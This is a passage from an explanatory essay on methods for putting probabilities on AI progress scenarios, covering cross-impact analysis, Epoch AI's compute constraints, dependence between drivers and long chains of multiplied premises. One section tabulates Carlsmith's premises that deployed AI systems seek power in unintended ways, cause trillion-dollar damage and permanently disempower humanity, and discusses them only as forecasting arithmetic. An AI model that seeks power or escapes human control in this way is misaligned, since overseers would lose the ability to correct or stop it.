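### Cross-impact analysis

In cross-impact analysis, forecasters consider two drivers at a time. The method grew out of *Future*, a game that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed in the 1960s for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. Possible events were written on cards, and players rolled a die to find out whether an event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the probabilities of other events. Gordon and Hayward developed the idea into a forecasting method in 1968, and later versions used a computer to run the game many times and count the outcomes.

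Early versions dealt with events that either happen or don't. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, allowed several outcomes per factor and gave the cross-impact a precise meaning. It is a multiplier, the number of times more likely one outcome becomes if we know that another occurs:

*C* = P(*a* | *b*) / P(*a*)

A multiplier of 1 means the two outcomes are independent, so the calculations above effectively set every multiplier to 1. The multiplier is the same whichever of the two outcomes is taken as given, which halves the number of questions. It can differ from 1 even if neither outcome causes the other. For example, a smoke alarm and a heat alarm in the same building tend to go off together, although neither sets off the other.

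Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, turned this into a procedure:

1. Experts list the uncertain factors and their possible outcomes, and give each outcome a probability.
2. For pairs of outcomes, they estimate the multiplier. They can skip pairs they know nothing about.
3. Software builds up the combinations by adding one factor at a time. At each step it finds probabilities that fit the multipliers as closely as possible while matching the probabilities from step 1 exactly.
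4. The software compares the multipliers implied by its result with the ones the experts gave, so that they can reconsider the worst mismatches.

The last step matters because people easily contradict themselves. In the running example, agents have a 40% chance of accelerating and research automation has a 50% chance. Suppose an expert says agents are 1.5 times as likely to accelerate if research automation does. The agents' chance is then 60% if research automation accelerates, and it must be 20% if it doesn't, to keep the overall chance at 40%. In general, the multipliers for one outcome must average 1 when weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes they are paired with.

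The highest multiplier she can consistently give is 2. If she said 2.2, agents would accelerate in 88% of the worlds where research automation does. Both would then accelerate in 44% of all worlds, more than the 40% she gave to accelerating agents in total. Because 88% sounds possible, few people would notice the inconsistency without doing the sum, and such errors get harder to spot as the number of pairs grows. In an example about the electricity supply of an imaginary island, Roponen and Salo show that a set of reasonable-looking multipliers leads to probabilities that add up to 101.4%.

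There are two ways to deal with contradictions between an expert's answers. Salo and colleagues prevent them by working out before each question which answers are still compatible with the earlier ones. They also let experts give a range instead of a single multiplier. However, early answers restrict later ones, and the calculations become difficult when there are many factors. Roponen and Salo accept the contradictions and look for the closest fit, so part of the result comes from the software and not from the expert. Order matters here too, because factors added early have more influence. They advise starting with factors that the later ones don't affect.

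A full set of pairwise multipliers for four drivers with three courses each has 54 entries. For 11 such drivers it has 495, far fewer than the 177,147 possible combinations, but answers about pairs don't determine the probability of every combination. With four drivers, only 24 of the 54 multipliers can vary freely once each driver has its percentages. Those percentages require another eight numbers, so the expert supplies 32 in total, while the full set of probabilities requires 80.

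Multipliers for pairs of drivers miss any effect that involves three or more. For example, research automation might accelerate only if architectures and agents both do, which pairwise multipliers can't fully express. Many sets of probabilities also fit the same expert answers, so the software has to pick one. Roponen and Salo's software stays close to equal probabilities, which they think is appropriate when the experts have said nothing more. This is a reasonable default, though it resembles the tendency towards equal shares that Fox and Clemen found in people.

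Cross-impact analysis uses "scenario" more narrowly, to mean one combination of outcomes, so the method estimates P(*c*). A forecaster who wants probabilities for plateau, continued pace and acceleration still has to decide which combinations belong to each scenario, and the four rules gave very different answers at that step.

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They "strongly recommended" that AI companies collect expert forecasts in structured rounds, but only "encouraged" them to use cross-impact analysis. They also noted that Kilian and colleagues had used the method in 2023 to generate scenarios for the global development of AI.

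### Consistent scenarios without probabilities

Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, uses expert scores instead of probabilities. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. A combination of states is consistent if every factor is in the state that receives the highest total score from the other factors' states.

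In an invented example, accelerating research automation gives +2 to accelerating agents, 0 to agents at their present pace and −2 to agents on a plateau. An architecture plateau gives −1, 0 and +1 to the same three outcomes, and robotics has no effect. The totals are +1 for accelerating agents, 0 for continued pace and −1 for a plateau, so only accelerating agents are consistent with a world where research automation accelerates and architectures plateau. The analyst repeats the test for each driver, and the combination fails if any driver fails.

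The test is strict, and a combination fails whether it misses by one point or ten. Salo and colleagues point out that only three of 324 combinations pass in one of Weimer-Jehle's own examples, which has five factors. They also constructed sets of scores for which no combination passes.

That is a poor basis for probabilities, though it may be acceptable for a group that wants a few coherent stories to discuss. A score of +2 has no fixed relation to odds. The three surviving combinations might be equally likely, one might be far likelier than the others, or all three together might have only a 10% chance. A combination that fails the test may still be possible. Salo and colleagues work on the safety of nuclear waste stores, where ignoring the failed combinations could mean underestimating the danger.

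The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, took a similar approach using judgement alone. It built the scenarios in *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents will be able to make AI research at least three times as fast. These questions have 512 possible sets of answers. CFG discarded the sets it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, checking pairs and triplets of answers first, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

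CFG chose the nine questions to be as independent as possible, leaving out causes and consequences of other factors. Even so, it made a strong claim about dependence by ruling out an arms race between the United States and China in worlds without automated AI research, because it judged that AI would then not be urgent enough for the two governments. The team also dropped worlds where powerful openly available models are not misused on a large scale, and said this was because misuse matters more for policy, not because such worlds are unlikely. That is reasonable for a planning exercise, but the probabilities of the remaining worlds, like those of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios, should not add up to 100%.

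### A panel of simulated experts

All these methods need many expert answers, and Ross and Ross (2026) tried getting them from a language model. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, they had one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts discussing Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The experts covered policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. Ross and Ross instructed them to argue and not to agree too quickly, but required them to reach one shared answer on each point.

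The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three states each, which makes more than 14 million combinations. It then scored how each state of each factor would affect each state of the other factors. That works out to 1,890 scores, more than most human panels would be willing to give. The panel also gave each score a confidence level from 1 to 5.

Ross and Ross used the confidence levels to add randomness to the balance method. Each run of their simulation changed the scores a little, with larger changes to scores with lower confidence levels. It also added random shocks, then let the 15 factors adjust to each other in five-year steps, producing one path from 2025 to 2050. They measured how robust a scenario was by how often it stayed consistent when the scores changed.

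A scenario that survives in 70% of runs doesn't depend much on the exact scores, but that doesn't make it 70% likely. If the scores are wrong in the same direction, a scenario can survive in every run and still never happen.

The simulated experts are also less independent than a human panel. The main reason for asking five people is that people with different careers make partly different mistakes. When one model plays all five roles, it draws on the same training each time, so agreement among the roles is weak evidence. Ross and Ross mention that different AI models could play the different experts, which would help somewhat. They kept the full discussion, more than 250,000 words, so readers can check the reasoning behind any score. This is an advantage over human workshops, which rarely record their disagreements. The study had not been peer reviewed when they released it in April 2026,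 and they acknowledge that a combination can pass the consistency test without being a coherent story.

For AI drivers, this seems most useful as a first draft. A model could fill in all 54 multipliers in minutes, and human experts could then correct the few that change the result.

### Simulation, and the slowest constraint in practice

Instead of using a table of combinations, a simulation model draws a value for each input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that end in a scenario estimates its probability. Models in which progress feeds back on itself work this way too. Simulations are weakest at estimating rare outcomes. In 10,000 simulations of the running example under the fastest-driver rule, the expected number of plateaus is 0.5, so most sets of 10,000 runs would show none.

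Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published a well-known calculation of this kind in 2024. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* asks how large a training run would be feasible by the end of the decade. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ of them. The analysis covers four constraints and estimates the largest run that each would allow, giving ranges meant to contain the true value with 80% probability:

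| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electricity, at a single site | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity, across several US regions | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Latency is the time data takes to pass through a model. Some steps have to wait for others, so beyond a certain size a training run can't finish in a reasonable time, however many chips it has.

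Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4, would probably be feasible. The trend of fourfold growth a year would lead to roughly the same size. Electricity was the constraint most likely to bind first, followed by chips. The lower ends of the ranges for chips and data are both below 2 × 10²⁹, so either could be the limit instead. A simulation allows for this by finding the tightest constraint in each simulated run, while comparing only the middle estimates would suggest that electricity is always the limit.

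The slowest-driver rule suits this problem because chips cannot train a model without electricity. Within this rule, the calculation uses the fastest-driver rule wherever a company has a choice. A company can train at one large site or across several, and it will choose whichever allows the larger run, so the calculation takes the *maximum* of the two. If the company uses several sites, the connections between them can also limit the run, so the calculation takes another minimum there. Epoch AI also allowed for links between the inputs, for example by assuming that heavy investment in chips tends to go with heavy investment in power.

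The appliedAI Institute's four drivers are much less like a chain, because stalled progress in robotics would not stop coding agents from improving. The slowest-driver rule would therefore exaggerate the chance of a plateau. The fastest-driver rule is no better, since cheap humanoid robots alone would not make AI research take off. The rule that links research automation to architectures or agents comes closest of the four to the institute's description of acceleration.

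In September 2025 Epoch AI returned to the same limits in *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. It found scaling harder than before, but concluded that none of the constraints would clearly stop the trend before 2030. On that trend, the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of the report. Public human-written text might run out before 2027, but Epoch expects images, video and AI-generated data to fill the gap. The 2024 analysis had left out AI-generated data to be cautious.

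The assumption about training length changed in the opposite direction. In 2024 Epoch AI expected training runs to last about three times as long by 2030, which would reduce the power needed by spreading the same work over more time. The 2025 report found tentative signs that the length was levelling off at about two months. If runs don't get longer, a run of the same size would draw roughly three times as much power as under the 2024 assumption.

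The 2025 figures also suggest that the chip constraint could bind sooner than "not before 2030" implies. Epoch AI expected the compute of the largest runs to grow four- to fivefold a year and the total installed capacity of leading AI chips to grow 2.3-fold. A large run was using about 2.5% of that capacity, but at those rates the share would roughly double every year. In 2028 or 2029 it would reach about 26%, the share that the 2024 analysis had assumed one company could devote to a single run. This calculation is rough, and more efficient use of chips would delay the date, but it shows that a constraint that looks distant can still bind within the forecast period.

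Electricity remained the main worry in other work from the same period. In April 2025, PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported the institute's estimate that, if trends held, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* put the capacity of all AI data centres in the United States at about 5 gigawatts.

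A search for the slowest constraint can show that growth in compute may have to slow down, or that nothing obvious stands in its way, but it can't give a probability of acceleration. The 2025 report names the automation of research as something that could take progress above the trend, but a calculation of feasible compute doesn't cover that. For scenario probabilities, the analysis is most useful as evidence about a plateau. That evidence is incomplete, since capability could level off while compute keeps growing, or companies could decide that the next training run isn't worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

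Epoch AI's 2026 updates, collected in *AI scaling*, show that the supply of computing power is still growing fast. The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or slightly more than tripled each year. The capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Both rates are slower than the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute that the 2025 report projected.

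A newer concern in those updates is that customers' use of AI appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. The 2024 analysis assumed that a leading company would devote about 80% of its compute to training. If companies shift chips from training to serving customers, the largest training runs will stop growing sooner than if only the supply of chips and electricity limited them. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they could still expand by outbidding other users.

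## Drivers that stall or accelerate together

The calculations above assumed that the drivers are independent, which simplified the arithmetic but is implausible. Someone who learned that AI agents had stopped improving would probably think robots were more likely to stop improving too, which makes the two drivers *dependent*.

Drivers can be dependent because an outside cause acts on several of them at once. A shortage of advanced chips would hold back architectures, agents and research automation together, because all three need computers to train and run models. A sharp fall in investment or a legal halt to training the largest models would have much the same effect. Drivers can also be dependent because one affects another. For example, agents run on AI models, so they can't improve for long once models stop improving.

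The probability that two drivers stall together depends on how strong their dependence is, whatever its source. The source matters more for anticipating a stall. A forecaster should watch the common cause, such as chip supply, if there is one, or the driver that influences the others. Anything that revives that driver will also help the others.

The appliedAI Institute acknowledges that its four drivers are not independent and lists seven ways one helps another. For example, better architectures make agents more reliable, and better planning by agents improves the control of robots. Some of these influences form loops. The institute discusses causes that the drivers share elsewhere, as baseline conditions. These include the small number of factories that make the most advanced chips, and electricity grids that in many regions can't supply new data centres quickly.

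The institute leaves compute out of its drivers on the grounds that it affects all scenarios alike. That holds for the data centres companies are already building, but not for the possibility that the chips never arrive, which would make a plateau more likely and acceleration less likely. Such a failure would also affect every driver at once, making it the most obvious way for them all to stall together.

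### The argument for a 5% plateau

The institute's argument for giving a plateau only 5% runs roughly like this:

1. All four drivers are advancing strongly. For example, the best score on OSWorld, a test of how well AI can operate an ordinary computer, jumped from 12% to 73%, and humanoid robots have reached success rates above 99% in some factories.
2. A plateau would require progress to reverse in all four drivers at once.
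3. Nothing in the drivers themselves points to such a reversal, and no major expert predicts stagnation.
4. The "only plausible path" to a plateau is therefore an external shock, such as a major safety incident, a geopolitical disruption or a shortage of resources.
5. A plateau is therefore very unlikely.

The second premise sets a stricter condition than a plateau requires. The institute says AI systems still improve a little on a plateau, so a driver only has to slow down, not reverse. The third premise is true only in the narrow sense that Bengio and colleagues don't predict stagnation, though they do consider it plausible.

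The fourth premise implies that the drivers are dependent, because an external shock could stall several of them at once. A safety incident would stop progress mainly by making governments halt development, and a conflict would stop it by cutting off chips, but the institute excluded both regulation and compute from its drivers. If only a shock can cause a plateau, good news about agents and robots is weak evidence against a plateau, and the 5% must be the chance of a shock multiplied by the chance that a shock leads to a plateau. For example, a 10% chance of a shock and a 50% chance that it leads to a plateau would give 5%, but the institute estimates neither number.

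The institute's list of events that would make it revise the probabilities is also hard to reconcile with the fourth premise. For example, the institute expects a plateau to become more likely if leading models keep failing in ways that don't improve, and that would be ordinary stagnation with no shock involved.

### How much difference dependence makes

In the running example, architectures have a 10% chance of stalling, agents and research automation 5% each, and robotics 20%. If the drivers are independent, the chance that all four stall is 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

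Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a shock, and each driver has an 80% chance of stalling in a shock. All four then stall in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41% of shocks, which adds 0.05 × 41%, or about 2.05 percentage points, to the total.

For a fair comparison, each driver's overall chance of stalling has to stay the same. For agents, the shock accounts for 0.05 × 80% = 4 of the 5 percentage points. That leaves one point for the 95% of cases without a shock, so the chance that agents stall in those cases is 1 / 0.95 = 1.05%. The same adjustment gives 6.3% for architectures, 1.05% for research automation and 16.8% for robotics. Without a shock, all four stall together in only about one in a million cases, so the overall chance of all four stalling stays at 2.05%, about 400 times the figure under independence.

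No form of dependence can raise the total above 5%, the limit found earlier for a plateau in every driver, because a joint stall can't be more probable than the least probable single stall:

P(all four stall) ≤ min(10%, 5%, 5%, 20%) = 5%

The total reaches this limit if a shock with a 5% chance always stalls every driver, and agents and research automation never stall otherwise.

The limit is a quick way to check whether someone's probabilities are consistent. Someone who gives research automation a 2% chance of stalling, and believes that a plateau requires all four drivers to stall, can't give a plateau more than 2%. By the same reasoning, the institute, which gives a plateau 5%, must give each driver at least a 5% chance of stalling, though its verbal assessments don't make clear whether it would accept that.

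Dependence has the opposite effect on the chance that *at least one* driver stalls. If stalls tend to happen together, more cases are left with no stall at all:

| Relation between the drivers | All four stall, % | At least one stalls, % |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls never coincide | 0 | 40 |
| Independent | 0.005 | 35.0 |
| 5% chance of a shared shock | 2.0 | 27.5 |
| Strongest possible dependence | 5 | 20 |

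The chance that all four drivers stall (first column) never exceeds 5%, and the chance that at least one stalls (second column) never falls below 20%, regardless of how the drivers are related. Whether a plateau requires four stalls or only one therefore matters more than how strongly the drivers depend on each other.

Acceleration works the same way. The chance that all four drivers accelerate is 1.2% under independence and can't exceed 20%, the chance that robotics accelerates. Suppose there is a 15% chance of a boom, perhaps because investment surges, in which each driver has a 90% chance of accelerating. If each driver's overall chance stays the same, the chance that all four accelerate rises to 10%, while the chance that at least one accelerates falls from 83% to 75%.

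Dependence between the drivers hardly changes the results of other rules. The average of the drivers' probabilities stays at 35% for acceleration because it uses only their separate percentages. Under the rule that acceleration needs research automation and either architectures or agents, the boom raises the probability only from 29% to just under 30%, because dependence makes the "and" condition more likely to be met and the "or" condition less likely.

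### Is one stall enough?

Shortly before it gives the 5%, the appliedAI Institute writes that in the plateau scenario "constraints in one area limit progress across all". That is close to the opposite of its second premise, because it means a stall in one area could be enough to cause a plateau. The institute's description of the scenario also suggests this, since it attributes the slowdown to current architectures and training methods running into diminishing returns or unforeseen bottlenecks.

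If a stall in architectures were enough to cause a plateau, the probability of a plateau in the running example would be 10%, whatever we assume about dependence. If a stall in either architectures or research automation were enough, the probability would be 14.5% under independence and between 10% and 15% otherwise. Both figures exclude robotics, which could stall without holding back the other drivers.

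In the example, architectures have a 10% chance of stalling and agents have a 5% chance, so agents must keep improving in at least half of the cases where architectures stall. If a stall in architectures always spread to the other drivers, all four would stall, as the second premise says, but each of the other drivers, including agents, would then need at least a 10% chance of stalling.

This inconsistency can easily arise when people assess drivers one at a time. An expert asked about agents may assume that everything else continues as before, and so estimate only the chance that agents stall because of problems with agents. The calculation requires the chance that they stall for any reason, including problems with other drivers.

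Agents could also keep improving for a while even if the models they run on don't. Developers can give them better tools and memory, or let cheaper models make more attempts at a task. Over 36 months, that might be enough to avoid a plateau even if architectures stall. Still, with the example's invented percentages, a figure near 10% fits the institute's description of a plateau better than one below 5%.

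### Long chains of probabilities

The plateau argument gives an outcome a low probability because several things would have to happen together. Two well-known AI forecasts use the same reasoning with longer lists of conditions and have met similar objections.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that by 2070 people permanently lose control of the world to AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. He first published the argument in 2021. It has six premises, and each percentage assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

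| Premise | Probability, % |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands the uses of power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65 |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80 |
| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40 |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65 |
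| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95 |

Multiplied together, these give about 5%. Multiplying is correct even if the premises depend on each other, as long as each percentage takes the earlier premises as given. Most of the dispute is about whether people can estimate percentages that way.

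Carlsmith himself named the main dangers of multiplying premises. Forecasters may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they judge a later one. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the result. The conclusion might also come true without all six premises being true, and he would add a percentage point or two for that. As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which give 4.6%. But he warned that short arguments can hide how many things must happen.

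Nate Soares, who thinks the risk is far higher, objected in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) that people who want to appear reasonably uncertain give each step a probability of around one half. With *n* steps, this pushes the product towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two.

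Soares also argued that if the first few steps come true, some underlying force probably makes the later ones likely too. His example of the mistake was an argument by the election forecaster Nate Silver, who listed the stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win.

Suppose a political candidate must survive six stages of a campaign. There is a 20% chance that she is a brilliant campaigner, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage. Otherwise, her chance at each stage is 40%. Her overall chance at any single stage is therefore 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%. If the stages were independent, her chance of surviving all six would be 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. It is actually 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, or 11%, because each success makes it more likely that she is brilliant. A forecaster who takes this into account would give her a 50% chance at the first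 stage, then 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87% at the later stages if she survives the earlier ones.

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith agreed that a factor like this should become a premise of its own, as it does in the calculation above. But he argued that some claims do need many separate things to happen, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He also doubted that a single factor links all the premises about AI. How hard it is to make AI safe seems to have little to do with how soon it arrives. The best link he could think of was that a particular thinker might be right about AI in general.

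Even if two drivers are unrelated in the world, a forecaster's estimates of them are linked when both estimates rely on the same sources. This affects the scenario probabilities just as a common cause does. Someone who expects fast progress in both agents and robotics because she trusts the same few experts should lower both estimates if those experts turn out to be wrong about agents.

Soares also objected that Carlsmith listed only what must happen for a catastrophe. One could instead list what must happen for humanity to survive, such as having enough time, an easy technical problem and a competent research community. If these had probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which Soares offered only as an illustration, the chance of survival would be 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*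 contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which every condition is necessary for catastrophe, with a later one by Soares, in which any of several conditions can cause it.

The plateau argument involves the same choice. The appliedAI Institute lists four things that must go wrong for AI to plateau. It could instead have listed four things that must go right for progress to continue: chips arrive, investors keep paying, training methods keep working and developers find enough data. If each had an independent 90% chance, all four would go right only 66% of the time. Carlsmith's reply applies here too, since progress might continue even if one of the four failed. Neither list is obviously the natural one, so a forecaster would do well to estimate the chance of a plateau from both and explain any difference.

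### Ten steps to less than 1%

A longer chain appeared in a 2023 essay contest on the future of AI, held by Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and companies will have deployed it at scale. The contest's judges had put the chance of such AI at about 10% to 45%.

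| Step, given the earlier ones | Probability, % |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60 |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40 |
| The cost of running it falls below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16 |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60 |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46 |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70 |
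| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90 |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70 |
| Pandemics don't | 90 |
| Severe economic depressions don't | 95 |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten probabilities and got 0.4%. They conceded that such a framework is "almost fated to produce low odds", and considered whether they had overlooked other routes to the same result or failed to condition each probability on the earlier steps. They concluded that they had done neither. Their steps were general enough not to require a particular algorithm, and they had assumed that a world on track for such AI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does.

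They added that success at an early step can make a later one *less* likely, a point critics of long chains tend to miss. Dependence between steps therefore doesn't always raise the product of their probabilities. For example, a government that sees a rival close to powerful AI might start a war, and voters who fear for their jobs might demand regulation. Their estimates of the risk of derailment by war and by regulation are higher for this reason.

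Still, at least two of the steps share a cause that should raise the total. Nobody knows how much computation such AI will need, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate spans at least eight orders of magnitude. If it needs little, it will be cheap to run, and companies will also find it easier to make enough chips. They said that their 46% for chips and electricity already reflected the earlier steps and would otherwise be substantially lower. A reader can't tell whether they adjusted it enough, but raising it to 80% would only bring the total to 0.7%. If cheap computation were certain instead, the total would be 2.5%. To reach 10%, the ten steps would need to average about 79%, while theirs average about 58% (both are geometric means, which suit products). The objection about conditioning therefore has to apply to most of the steps to change the conclusion much.

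Their 30% risk of derailment by war, spread evenly over 20 years, comes to about 5% in any three-year period, the same as the invented chance of a shock in the running example. The comparison is loose, because the 30% assumes a world close to transformative AI.

It is too early to score either forecast, but both are dated. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. He gave no new percentages for the premises, but he had told Soares that he was considering a stronger link between a trillion dollars of damage and a complete loss of human control. Raising that premise from 40% to 80% alone would bring the product to 10%. The case for one of his original doubts has also weakened. He gave a 20% chance that there would be no strong incentive to build AI with these properties, partly because agents that plan might not be very useful. AI companies now sell agents, although not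 yet ones that meet his full definition.

The 0.4% now looks further from expert opinion. The median answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey implied roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. That survey's definition is less demanding about physical work and cost, but dropping both the robot and cost steps would raise Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate to only about 4%. They also wrote that robots still couldn't do basic tasks after decades of effort. The appliedAI Institute now reports that humanoid robots are working in car and battery factories and that their prices are falling by 20–30% a year, though most run for only one to four hours on a charge. The 0.4% could still be right, since the experts may be mistaken and 2043 is 17 years away.

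### Does breaking up a question help?

One way to test a chain is to ask the same people about both the steps and the conclusion and see whether their answers agree. Good Judgment, a forecasting organisation, did this with Carlsmith's argument. Its superforecasters first worked alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform and updated their answers until May 2023.

Their median probabilities for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%. Their median probability that all six were true was 1%, about five times as high. Other routes to catastrophe don't explain the gap, because the question about all six premises also excluded them.

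This looks like the bias Soares described, but part of the gap could come from multiplying medians. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. One gives 90% and 20%, another 20% and 90%, and the third 20% for both. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying the medians gives 4%. Multiplying each forecaster's own two estimates gives 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. This gap is almost as large as the real one, even though each forecaster is consistent.

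Two individuals also gave both a longer and a shorter version, which avoids the problem with medians:

| Forecaster | Six premises multiplied, % | Shorter version, % |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5.1 | 4.6 (three premises) |
| Soares | 69 | 77 (three premises) |
| Superforecasters, medians | 0.2 | 1 (asked directly) |

Carlsmith's two figures are close, but he had tried to make his numbers consistent and had got used to thinking in terms of six premises. Soares expected his six-premise figures to come out lower, and produced them quickly to check. Neither case is a good test of whether extra steps lower an estimate. Together, the three cases suggest that they can, but don't show by how much.

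They also don't show which version is more accurate, because consistent estimates can still be wrong. A direct estimate can be worse than a product if the forecaster forgets how many things must go right. The superforecasters gave yet another answer when the question changed. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, and if it arrived by then, they gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, though for a wider range of catastrophes and a much later date.

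Breaking up the question helped show where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed, which is hard to see from their overall estimates of 5% and 1%. The superforecasters were more worried than he was about the first three premises, with a combined probability of 42% against his 21%, but far less worried about the last three, with 0.5% against his 25%. They expected powerful AI and thought it would be hard to make safe, but they didn't expect the damage to grow into a permanent loss of human control. They were also much less sure than Carlsmith that such a loss would count as an existential catastrophe, which is partly a question of values.

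## What weights mean and when equal weights are justified

The appliedAI Institute weights its four drivers "roughly equally", which seems cautious when you don't know which driver matters most. Most of the large body of research on prediction that seems to support equal weights concerns other kinds of weights, and not all of its results apply to drivers.

### Four things people call a weight

A weight can be the probability that one of several rival models is right. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI might transform the economy, based on how much computation it would take to train an AI that could do so. She considered six hypotheses from biology. One was that training would take roughly as much computation as a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and another was that it would take as much as all animals' nervous systems performed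 over the course of evolution. She gave the lifetime hypothesis 5%, the evolution hypothesis 10% and the other four 75% between them, and kept 10% for the possibility that none of the six applied. Since at most one can be right, the law of total probability justifies averaging their answers with these weights.

Drivers are parts of one process, so several can advance together. Agents and robots can both improve in the same world, so a 25% weight on robotics can't mean a 25% chance that robotics is "right". A driver's weight is a probability only in the unusual case described earlier, where a single driver determines the pace of AI and nobody knows which one.

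A weight can also express trust in a forecaster. Someone who averages five economists' growth forecasts may give more weight to the two with the best records. This kind of weight doesn't apply to a driver such as robotics, which has no forecasting record.

In an index, a weight is a coefficient. *Weights as Importance in Composite Indicators* (Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, 2011) notes that most indices are weighted averages of variables on a common scale, and that people take the weights to show how important each variable is. Such weights partly define what the index measures. A university ranking that gives half its weight to research largely defines a good university as one that does good research, and no later event can prove the ranking wrong.

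Finally, a weight can represent how much of one goal someone would give up for another. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a dispute in Denver, where the police wanted a new type of bullet that would stop attackers more reliably. Opponents said it caused far worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and arrived at three goals: stopping a person from shooting back, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each goal. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the goals equally. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them, and the city adopted it.

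Giving a driver a weight in an average implies a factual claim about how AI progress works, and that claim may be false. Suppose robotics has a weight of 25%. If its chance of accelerating rises by 20 percentage points and the other assessments stay the same, the average implies that the chance of the accelerated scenario rises by five points, whatever those other assessments are.

Such a weight is easy to confuse with a weight on goals. A labour ministry might want robotics to count double because robots threaten jobs it cares about. In the running example, this would lower the probability of acceleration from 35% to 32%, because robotics is the driver least likely to accelerate. The ministry's concern about robots would therefore lead it to expect slower progress.

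### Adding up predictors without fitting the weights

The best-known case for equal weights comes from psychology. A linear model multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes calls the model proper if its weights are fitted to past cases, so that its predictions match the outcomes as closely as possible, and improper if they come from another source, such as intuition, chance or a decision to make them all equal.

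One of his examples concerns 111 graduate students at the University of Oregon, whose teachers later rated them on a five-point scale. The predictors were a test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college. An equally weighted combination of the three had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). When weights were fitted to half the students and tested on the other half, the correlation was 0.38. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19, although that figure is based on just 23 of the students.

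Dawes compares the methods across five studies. For the random weights, he and a colleague drew 10,000 sets of weights per study and made sure only that each predictor counted in the right direction:

| Outcome to predict | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 students, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
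| Grades of the same 90 students, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of the 111 Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
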